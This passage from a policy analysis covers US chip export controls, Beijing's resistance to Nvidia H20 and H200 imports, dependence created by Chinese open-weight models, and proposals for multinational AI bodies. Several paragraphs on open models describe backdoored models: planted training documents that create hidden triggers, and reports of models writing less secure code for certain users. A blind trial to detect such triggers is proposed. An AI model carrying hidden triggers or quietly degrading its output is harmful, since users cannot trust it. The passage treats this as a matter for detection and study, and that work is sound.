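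Beijing has been willing to fund its chip industry. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites an industry estimate of well over $150 billion in Chinese government support for chips between 2014 and 2030, or at least $9 billion a year. Huawei expects $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Revenue isn't profit, but sales to customers who can't freely buy Nvidia's best chips now bring Huawei money on the same scale as state support for the whole industry.

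Washington has also combined denial with supply in a way that probably helped Chinese chipmakers. In the European Commission working paper *Throwing sand in the chips*, Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found that the controls introduced between 2020 and 2023 cut American chip exports to China by 21%, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The loss of some foreign chips left customers for Chinese producers, and China bought more of the machines those producers needed.

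| | China can buy chipmaking machines | China can't buy chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| **China can buy advanced chips** | Domestic chipmakers can expand but struggle for customers | Slowest substitution |
| **China can't buy advanced chips** | Fastest substitution | Domestic chipmakers have customers but can't make enough |

Selling chips while withholding chipmaking machines would therefore delay Chinese substitutes most, though it would give China more compute in the meantime. China in 2026 is somewhere between the two cells in the bottom row, because it can still buy many of these machines but not the best ones.

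Even supporters of controls don't expect China to stay dependent for good. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic", and that controls buy time. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also thinks China will probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. They disagree with opponents of controls mainly about whether controls speed this up, and by how much.

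### A list made before the outcomes

The 35 "stranglehold" technologies that *Science and Technology Daily* listed in 2018 could provide a fairer test than the famous cases. The newspaper chose them before anyone knew which ones China would master, so the list includes failures as well as successes. Researchers could record whether and when foreign suppliers cut off each technology, how much Beijing spent on it, and whether Chinese companies now buy the domestic version by choice. If China replaced the technologies it was refused sooner than the ones it could still buy, after adjusting for spending, that would be good evidence that denial produces home-grown substitutes.

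Governments don't choose what to refuse at random, though. Washington prefers to withhold things that China will find hard to copy, which would make refusal look less likely to produce substitutes than it is. Liu and colleagues' method would help here, because officials often consider controls and then drop them. Researchers should also compare working products, including their speed, price and failure rate, instead of patents where they can.

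Over the next two years, high-bandwidth memory will be a test of whether denial speeds up home-grown substitutes. Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024 but left most ordinary memory alone, and CXMT makes both. If CXMT closes the gap with foreign companies faster in high-bandwidth memory than it did in ordinary memory, the restriction probably helped it catch up. If Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory is still about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028, as Epoch AI forecasts, the restriction will have gained Washington several years.

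The effect of steady supply is harder to test, because Chinese companies would have to be able to buy advanced chips for years and expect to keep buying them. Washington has changed its chip rules too often since 2022 for that to happen.

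## What China did when American chips were on offer

Since 2025 the United States has twice offered China chips that it had earlier refused to sell. It offered the weakened H20 in the summer of 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government let in very few.

This episode comes closest to testing whether selling chips to a rival makes it dependent, but the test is very imperfect. Washington made both offers after years of export controls, withheld its best chips, and could have withdrawn its permission at any time.

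### The H20 returns to an empty market

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales there. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of the chip that quarter, some of it probably to customers who were stocking up. In July the government reversed itself and began issuing licences. Trump then announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales, but by late August it had not published a rule requiring this, according to Fortune (2025). A few Chinese customers had licences by then, yet Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for its second fiscal quarter.

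In the meantime, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over an alleged backdoor, and in August the government told companies to stop buying H20s. The Decoder reported in *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* that Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s and halted production with finished silicon at a packaging company. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had insulted some Chinese leaders and helped prompt the August guidance. In September, regulators extended the campaign to the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Decoder's *China orders Bytedance and Alibaba to cancel Nvidia AI chip purchases*.

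From August to October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s. That was a few thousand chips, or roughly 1% of what it had sold in the quarter of the ban. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, Nvidia attributed the low sales to geopolitical trouble and a more competitive Chinese market.

Beijing then moved from advice to requirements. In November 2025 Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

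### The H200 gets as far as Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 performs about six times as well as the H20. Within weeks Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200 chips at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had some 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*, a Russian summary of Reuters reporting.

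The formal terms came in January, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications one by one instead of presuming denial, if the exporter met several conditions:

- Exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
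- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give Washington a list of remote users linked to China and several other countries.

Covington's *US Commerce Department revises license review policy for exports* (2026) explains that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so Trump imposed a duty on imports of these chips in a separate proclamation to collect the 25%. The softer review covers only chips exported from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each chip bound for China has to enter the United States first and then be exported.

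Beijing's first response, or at least the reporting of it, was confused. It called in the big technology companies, told them in January to pause H200 purchases, and then limited buying to "special circumstances" such as university laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*. But *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent received permission that same month to buy more than 400,000. Both accounts could be right if the permission carried conditions that the companies could not meet.

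For months, no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. In late February a Commerce Department official told a House committee that none had gone there. On 22 April Lutnick told senators the same and blamed Beijing, which he said was keeping companies' investment "focused on their own domestic industry", according to The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*. His department wrote the licence terms, so he had a reason to blame Beijing. In May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had still delivered none, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). By 14 July a senior export official was reporting "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

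Deliveries rose in the summer. Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 H200s in August but could use them only in Hong Kong, which lies outside China's customs border, according to BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $27,000 each, that is at most about 90,000 H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the figure also covers other chips of the same generation.

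| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese demand | About 700,000 promised by Nvidia | Over 2 million ordered by December 2025 |
| Washington's approval | Licences for a few customers | About ten companies, up to 750,000 chips in all |
| Beijing's approval | None known after August 2025 | Reports range from over 400,000 in January 2026 to under 200,000 in July |
| Delivered | A few thousand in the autumn of 2025 | Probably under 90,000 by late October 2026 |
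| Made but stranded | Silicon for up to 700,000 | About 600,000 in Hong Kong |

The last figure comes from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that relies on two anonymous sources. At list price the stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, so most of it can't be in Nvidia's reported sales, and Nvidia or its distributors may still own it. If the figure is right, the stockpile equals about half of the AI compute that China probably has and is worth more than the $12 billion that Huawei expected to earn from AI chips in 2026.

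On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped all licensed shipments to China. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) reports that the Chinese account of the talks did not mention chips, and that Trump raised the possibility of selling Blackwell, the generation after the H200's, to China in two or three years. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that his administration had not approved Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell immediately. In early December there was no public sign that Beijing had released the Hong Kong stockpile.

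### How much Chinese companies wanted the chips

Chinese buyers wanted chips despite Beijing's caution. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it couldn't get enough AI chips, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company could not add servers as fast as customers' orders grew.

CNA reports that by late October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module. A complete server contains other parts, but they don't account for most of the difference.

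The most striking orders were for a weaker product, the RTX Pro 5500, a card made for professional desktop computers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Total Chinese orders passed 6 million, although Nvidia may be able to make only 3 million for the whole world in 2027. Customers who expect a supplier to ration its product often order more than they need, so real demand is probably lower. Nvidia reportedly told partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they ordered.

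Other buyers broke the rules. On the same day as Trump's H200 announcement, the US Justice Department described a network that had shipped or tried to ship at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. In February an American enforcement official told Congress, "there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to The Indian Express' *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to Congress, after 11 hours of questioning, that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but said the company hadn't known.

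Renting compute abroad was probably China's biggest channel for using American chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule on remote access might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue in a year. That is over four times what licensed sales to China would bring in over a year if every quarter matched their one good one. Nvidia may lose nothing, since it expects other customers to take the chips, but the forecast roughly indicates how much of the region's demand depended on Chinese tenants.

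### Four explanations for Beijing's refusal

Beijing has never published its guidance, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from what it allowed and blocked. Four motives could explain the pattern, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What Beijing should do if it is right |
|---|---|
| Distrust of the supplier | Restrict sensitive and state-linked uses first, and prefer chips that American officials have not handled |
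| Protection of Chinese chipmakers | Block foreign chips where Chinese ones are good enough, and make exceptions where they aren't |
| Bargaining for better chips | Refuse the weaker chip, then accept the stronger one |
| Dislike of the terms | Buy when the terms are light and hold back when they are heavy |

The order of events is consistent with distrust as a motive. Beijing acted first on the chip that its regulator had alleged had a hidden backdoor, and its strictest rule covered data centres built with state money. Officials also reportedly worried that someone could tamper with the H200s during a detour through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*.

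Later, in July 2026, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy some H200s for training models, as long as they favoured Chinese processors for inference. This makes sense if the government's main fear is losing supplies or repairs. A company can postpone its next training run if that happens, but a service that millions of people use every day needs more chips as it grows. The decision fits less well with spying as the main fear, because it lets developers do their most valuable work on the suspect chips.

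**Protection** of domestic chipmakers predicts the same split between training and inference, and it also explains why Beijing treated the H200 differently from the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials claimed that domestic chips already matched the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, and Beijing blocked both. The H200 was better than anything made in China, and some got in. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that regulators also considered letting companies import H200s only if they bought Chinese chips too. A government worried only about a hostile supplier would have had little reason to consider that condition.

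The objection is that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the gap, so keeping 600,000 H200s in a warehouse deprives Chinese developers of compute and brings Huawei few extra customers. A planner thinking ahead to 2030 might accept this, since the shortage also pushes developers to help Huawei improve its software.

Beijing turned down a weak American chip in August 2025. By December that looked like bargaining, because Washington was offering a chip six times as powerful. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Nvidia*, a German report based on Reuters, says some companies showed little interest in weaker chips at first because they hoped Washington would loosen its rules. By October 2026 they had lost that hope and were scrambling for desktop cards.

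The Chinese government did not take the better chip in large numbers when it became available. It might have been holding out for Blackwell, but by that reasoning refusing any chip would count as bargaining. The requests Chinese negotiators made are better evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that they wanted Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own processors. That concession would help China make its own chips. After Shenzhen, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Beijing's aim as stopping a "spiral of additional export controls", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. This also suggests that getting more finished chips was not Beijing's top priority.

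**The terms** explain some of the delay. In February the American conditions were still holding up shipments, and in May one of Reuters' sources said that an unexplained change on the American side had partly triggered Beijing's guidance against buying. The terms don't explain why Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, since the 15% charge on it had only been announced by then. They also don't explain why chips piled up in Hong Kong, since most of those had presumably already passed the American tests and had their duty paid. Price wasn't the obstacle either, because the duty on a $27,000 chip is at most $6,750, which is small compared with what buyers were paying on the unofficial market. Beijing may have minded the list of remote users much more, but that objection is hard to distinguish from distrust.

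Protection of domestic chipmakers and fear of a cut-off fit the record best. These motives are hard to separate because Beijing wants its own chipmakers partly so that it can survive a cut-off. Bargaining probably played some part in the timing. The terms seem to have slowed a trade that Beijing would have limited anyway.

### Locked-in customers, unwilling government

The episode supports half of the case for selling. Chinese developers were locked in, and were still paying large premiums for Nvidia's chips more than a year after Beijing began discouraging purchases. But this did not lead to lasting sales, because Beijing intervened. Advocates of the sales in Washington noticed this early. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by David Sacks, the White House adviser who led the push for sales, that China was "rejecting"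 the H200.

Beijing's limits on American chips still left Chinese companies dependent on American technology abroad. Partly because they couldn't bring chips home, they rented a great deal of compute overseas, which the November 2026 rule then put at risk. Washington can cut off rented compute more easily than it can take back chips already in China.

Defenders of selling can fairly argue that Washington never tried the strategy properly. Nvidia dominated China's market before the controls tightened, and the later offers were for older chips under revocable licences. This argument also implies that selling worked best before anyone adopted it as a strategy, under conditions that Washington can't easily recreate.

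The refusal is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to an offer to share AI's gains, because nobody made one. Washington asked for no restraint in return for the chips, charged full price, took a quarter of the value for itself and promised nothing about the following year. China's response to an offer to share gains would depend a good deal on which of the four explanations is right. If Beijing was protecting Huawei, it has no similar reason to turn down medicines or money, which don't compete with Huawei. If it was bargaining or disliked the terms, a better offer might succeed. Only distrust would carry over to such an offer, and it would most weaken promises about the distant future.

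### Tests that would separate the motives

The RTX Pro 5500 could be the next test of whether Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers or objecting to the terms of the H200 deal. The card complies with American rules, so it needs no H200-style licence, detour or duty. If Beijing lets large numbers in, the terms of the H200 deal mattered more than they now appear to. If Beijing is protecting its chipmakers, it should hold the cards back, because companies want them mainly for inference, where Chinese chips come closest to being good enough. Nvidia is rationing the cards, so low sales will be hard to interpret unless somebody counts the orders that Chinese officials refuse.

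If a company from a country that Beijing trusts more offered a comparable chip, Beijing's response would show whether it limits American chips because it distrusts Washington or because it wants to protect Huawei from competition. It would welcome the chip in the first case and limit it in the second. No such chip exists at the moment. A weaker test is to compare how officials treat American goods that China can't make with how they treat those it can, in data centres of equal sensitivity.

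Washington could test explanations for China's response by changing one condition at a time. It could stop routing the H200s through the United States and keep the other terms, or it could offer a small batch of Blackwells on the H200's terms. If Beijing quickly approved the Blackwells, that would support the bargaining explanation.

The quantities should be easier to establish than the motives. The Commerce Department knows how many chips it licensed and for whom, and Nvidia knows who owns the stock in Hong Kong. Lutnick is due to testify in public on 17 December, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify publicly on Nvidia chip exports*, and senators could ask him about both.

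## Do open-weight models share benefits without dependence?

While Beijing was keeping most American chips out of China, Chinese companies were giving away many of their models, and American companies were building on them. Publishing a model's weights looks like a way to share AI without creating dependence. The strongest American models are closed, so the best evidence on how this works comes from users of Chinese models, many of them in the United States.

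### A copy that keeps working

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can run it on their own computers, where its maker can't control it. The maker can take down the download page, and its government can forbid further releases, but neither affects existing copies. API customers have no such protection, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026.

Beijing accepts this limit in the AI export controls it proposed in October 2026. China's Ministry of Commerce said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry may have wanted to reassure foreign developers, but it couldn't have enforced a recall anyway. Only the user's own government has much power over a saved copy, because it can fine a company for running one.

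A saved copy therefore greatly reduces the supplier's leverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an up-to-date model is worth 100 a month to a customer who would need six months to find another supplier. An API customer who loses access loses 600. A customer with a saved copy loses only what newer versions would have added. If the copy's value halves every year as better models appear, that loss is about 93 over the six months. If the chance of being cut off is 50% for refusing a demand and 10% for agreeing, the supplier could extract a concession worth 240 from the API customer and about 37 from the customer with a saved copy. If models age twice as fast, the 37 rises to about 67.

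### Where dependence remains

A country that uses an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would occupy 25 of them. Even a country that can afford them has to persuade Nvidia or Huawei to sell, and US licence rules apply to the chips whatever model runs on them. Small models can run on a laptop, but they are much less capable.

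Customers also need skilled people. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) describes a House investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, which found that Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Few organisations have engineers who can do that, so most rent an open model from a hosting company. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Such users depend more on the host than on the Chinese developer, and they can change hosts because several companies offer the same weights.

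The developer's fixes are harder to replace. The owner of a closed model can repair a flaw for every customer at once, but someone running a saved copy has to notice the flaw and then repair it or wait for a new version.

Users of an open-weight model still depend on its developer to release the weights of the next version, which may never happen. This is probably the largest dependence that remains, because an old model loses value quickly. By November 2026 Alibaba had unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Companies that had built on earlier Qwen models could keep using them but couldn't download the new one.

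Licences matter less, though they vary. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that published weights don't necessarily come with the training data or with unrestricted rights to modify and redistribute the model. Alibaba has released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable as long as the user keeps to its terms, so a stricter licence on the next release would not change the terms of those earlier ones.

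Hidden behaviour is the form of dependence that users find hardest to measure. A developer, or someone who tampers with the training data, can make a model behave normally until a particular word or situation appears. Researchers showed in 2025 that a few hundred planted documents could create a simple trigger in models of very different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could plant subtler behaviour. Open weights give outside researchers more to examine, but nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code.

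Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. CrowdStrike found a similar pattern in DeepSeek when prompts mentioned Tibet. Neither finding shows that anyone intended this behavior. The House investigators cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren finds this warning "a bit handwavy", since the same could be true of any AI system. DoorDash, another company the investigators questioned, treats all its models' output as untrusted, which is a sensible precaution with American models too.

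### How far open models trail

From January to May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. The gap in scores was about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag in cyber skills was six to seven months in October, and that the leading open model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

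The true gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. It found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts to keep their questions secret, and a host that runs a model badly makes the gap look larger than it is.

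Chinese laboratories released the largest open models in nearly every month from January to August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Jernite and colleagues found that 15 organisations in China, four in the United States and eight elsewhere had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025. Because the strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, the open-closed gap is now largely the gap between the two countries. That may change if more Chinese developers follow Alibaba.

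Estimates of China's share of open-weight model use vary. A Stanford analysis, which The Decoder covers in *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41% over the year to spring 2026. The two estimates cover different periods and may also differ in how they treat models without a clear home country, which make up about half of all downloads.

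Download counts are a poor guide to the newest models, because models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads and no model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August. Figures on what people build are more informative. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were adapted from Chinese models. In August 2026, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines.

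### Xi's offers to developing countries

Xi Jinping has made open models part of China's diplomacy. In July 2026 he warned a conference in Shanghai that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026). He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years.

In September he took the offer to the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He said China would "be a pioneer in establishing a Brics AI open source community", according to Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics*. He said China would also help members develop and apply large language models, and he proposed a separate shared cloud platform for the digital economy.

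The summit's declaration committed members only to broader cooperation on access to AI and mentioned neither the community nor the platform, according to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*. India, which hosted the summit, is funding its own models. China will chair BRICS in 2027 and could propose both ideas again then.

The two proposals would create very different amounts of dependence. A member that downloads a model through the community keeps it, while one that moves its government services onto a Chinese-run cloud has a supplier that can monitor its use and cut off its access. Many countries are already in that position with American cloud companies.

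### Generosity or market capture

At a Washington panel in June 2026, Emily Weinstein warned that the spread of Chinese AI in poorer countries could become a "Huawei model on steroids", Axios reported. Huawei won telecoms contracts around the world partly through low prices, and countries that bought its networks found them expensive to replace. Weinstein said China could offer models along with the infrastructure to run them, free or at much lower cost. She was worried about the servers at least as much as the weights, and a country that runs Qwen on machines it chose itself largely avoids the problem.

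The House investigators describe America's possible dependence on Chinese models as part of a "deliberate PRC strategy", but their own evidence suggests that buyers have a simpler motive. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere said they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Jernite and colleagues describe Chinese companies that publish weights but still earn money from deployment, integration and specialised applications, and that also receive foreign developers' improvements.

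Beijing has accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). American calls for openness are unlikely to ease this suspicion, because their advocates mostly present open models as a weapon against China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States needed more of them to counter China, and the Manhattan Institute wants American technology to be the foundation on which the rest of the world builds, which a Chinese official could also call market capture.

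The institute proposes that American laboratories publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law. The laboratories want that protection so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. The institute concedes that the range of suitable models is narrow, since each has to beat the Chinese alternatives and still be safe to publish. If open models trail by four months, an American laboratory would have to publish a model less than about four months old to beat them, while it could still charge a high price for it. If the gap is nearer eight months, the company could wait longer.

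### What openness does to a bargain

Criminals as well as hospitals can use published weights. In October 2026, researchers at CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson. DeepSeek cannot cut off attackers who have downloaded its model, as an API owner could by closing their accounts. Some Chinese developers now try to reduce the danger before release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model, Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. However, users may be able to restore some of the removed functions by retraining an open model. Closed models usually acquire a dangerous skill first, which gives governments a few months to prepare before open models catch up.

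The leader also can't monitor how people use published weights, so it should publish only if it expects to gain more from sharing than it would lose from unchecked misuse. With the starting numbers in the earlier surveillance calculation, it should keep the model closed.

An open release also benefits the rival before it has promised anything. The rival gets the same benefit whether it signs a deal or keeps racing, so the release gives it no added reason to sign. If the model helps the rival's developers catch up, that reduces its incentive to sign, much as receiving chips in advance would.

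A leader could threaten to stop publishing model weights, but it can't withhold the next release from China while publishing it for Brazil. Carrying out the threat would hurt every user, including those the leader wants to win over.

A rival can run an open-weight model without trusting the leader's promises or sending it any prompts, which may calm some fears. But China already has strong open models. An American release no better than those would give China little it lacks. A better one would also give its new abilities to hackers and help Chinese laboratories train their next models. Open release therefore suits modest sharing with poorer countries far better than a bargain with China over restraint.

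### Who has moved to restrict releases

China has gone further than the United States. In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reported that the talks also covered open models and that such limits could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries.

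The October proposal would require a licence to export the core technology of a model, including its weights, if the model meets any of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists them:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached this by October, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.
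- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use.

The last test could catch a fairly weak model simply because many foreigners use it. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* adds that deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export. Much therefore depends on how the model leaves China:

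| Route abroad for a covered model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Its maker had already published the weights | Outside the controls |
| Its maker publishes the weights now | Automatic licence |
| Its maker runs it on its own servers abroad | Possible automatic licence |
| A foreign company runs it under a private contract | Ordinary licence |

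The first and third rows are favourable to foreign users, but they also put Beijing in a stronger position than before, because it would have a record of each major release and a procedure it could later tighten. Under part of that procedure, companies have already had to register exports of the listed technologies, including licences for model weights, since 16 October, while the promised easing for open source awaits the final rules, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine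 And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

Washington has mostly left open models alone. In August the White House told AI companies that American open-weight models would be exempt from its voluntary testing of advanced models before release, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review them later if their abilities jump. Washington hasn't restricted Chinese open models either. In November officials were considering requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose publicly which Chinese open models they use, which might embarrass some into switching.

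Neither government is known to have blocked an open release. Alibaba held back Qwen's weights, perhaps because of the October proposal, a wish to charge for its best model, or both.

### What Qwen's users do next

Alibaba's decision is a good test of how much dependence open weights create. Qwen was the most common base for derived models in 2026. If developers move to DeepSeek, Zhipu or an American model within a few months, they depended little on Alibaba. If they stay on ageing Qwen models or pay for Alibaba's API, the free weights helped Alibaba capture a market. Researchers can see part of this on Hugging Face, where developers usually name the model they started from, but private use will be harder to track.

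A blind trial is needed to test how well inspectors can detect hidden behaviour in open models. One team would plant triggers in some copies of a model, and other teams would try to identify those copies. The share they caught would show how far to trust an inspection that finds nothing wrong with a Chinese or American model. The trial should include subtle behaviour, such as writing slightly weaker code for certain customers, because gibberish is easy to spot.

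The final Chinese rules will show whether Beijing intends to share open models freely or ration them. The best sign would be how quickly it approves the first strong model that meets one of the three tests and that American companies badly want. No American laboratory has published a model clearly stronger than China's best since Chinese developers caught up in open weights. If one does, researchers could gauge whether openness reassures a rival by watching whether Beijing lets state-funded projects build on the model. Permission would suggest that Chinese officials distrust American control more than American technology.

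## Could a multinational body supply AI that no single state controls?

Users can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but its developer decides whether they get the next one. A body owned by many governments could in principle promise the next model too. If no single member could stop the supply, a lagging state could rely on the body without relying on its rival. Researchers have proposed several such bodies for AI, and China has founded one of its own. Governments have also shared satellites and nuclear fuel through jointly owned bodies, which gives some evidence of what happens when members disagree.

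### Four designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies. The Collaborative would buy access to advanced models or help build them, then pass them on to countries that commercial developers serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi buys vaccines in bulk for poor countries. More tentatively, Ho and colleagues suggest that membership could be a reward for states that accept limits on military AI. They also think a neutral coalition with strong AI of its own might make falling behind less dangerous. But if the Collaborative only bought access, developers would still own the models, and their governments could cut off that access, as Washington did to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

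Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would stop everyone else from training a model with more than about 10²⁴ computing operations, and would refuse AI chips to countries that stayed out. Scientists would work in a heavily guarded facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. All signatories would share the results, starting with scientific and medical discoveries, but only a small, vetted group would take part in the research. A lagging state that joined would depend completely on MAGIC, because it would have given up its own programme.

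The limit on computing operations already looks dated. By October 2026, China's largest released model had used about 20 times that number, so MAGIC's members would have to ban models that companies already sell. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit over time, because better algorithms need less compute. They also left political feasibility aside. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes similar treaty proposals, including one that reserves models above 10²³ operations for a joint laboratory and forbids anyone to exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵.

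The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues is for "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and money but are too small to compete alone. It leaves out both the United States and China. Members would pool their researchers, data and compute, and the founders would decide whether to license the resulting models, run them centrally or publish them. The planned compute is modest. The five planned European gigafactories would have 500,000 chips between them. That would be about 4% of the compute that the five big American firms probably hold if each chip matched an H100, or about 12% if each did the work of three. Abecassis and colleagues reply that clever methods can partly make up for scale, as DeepSeek showed.

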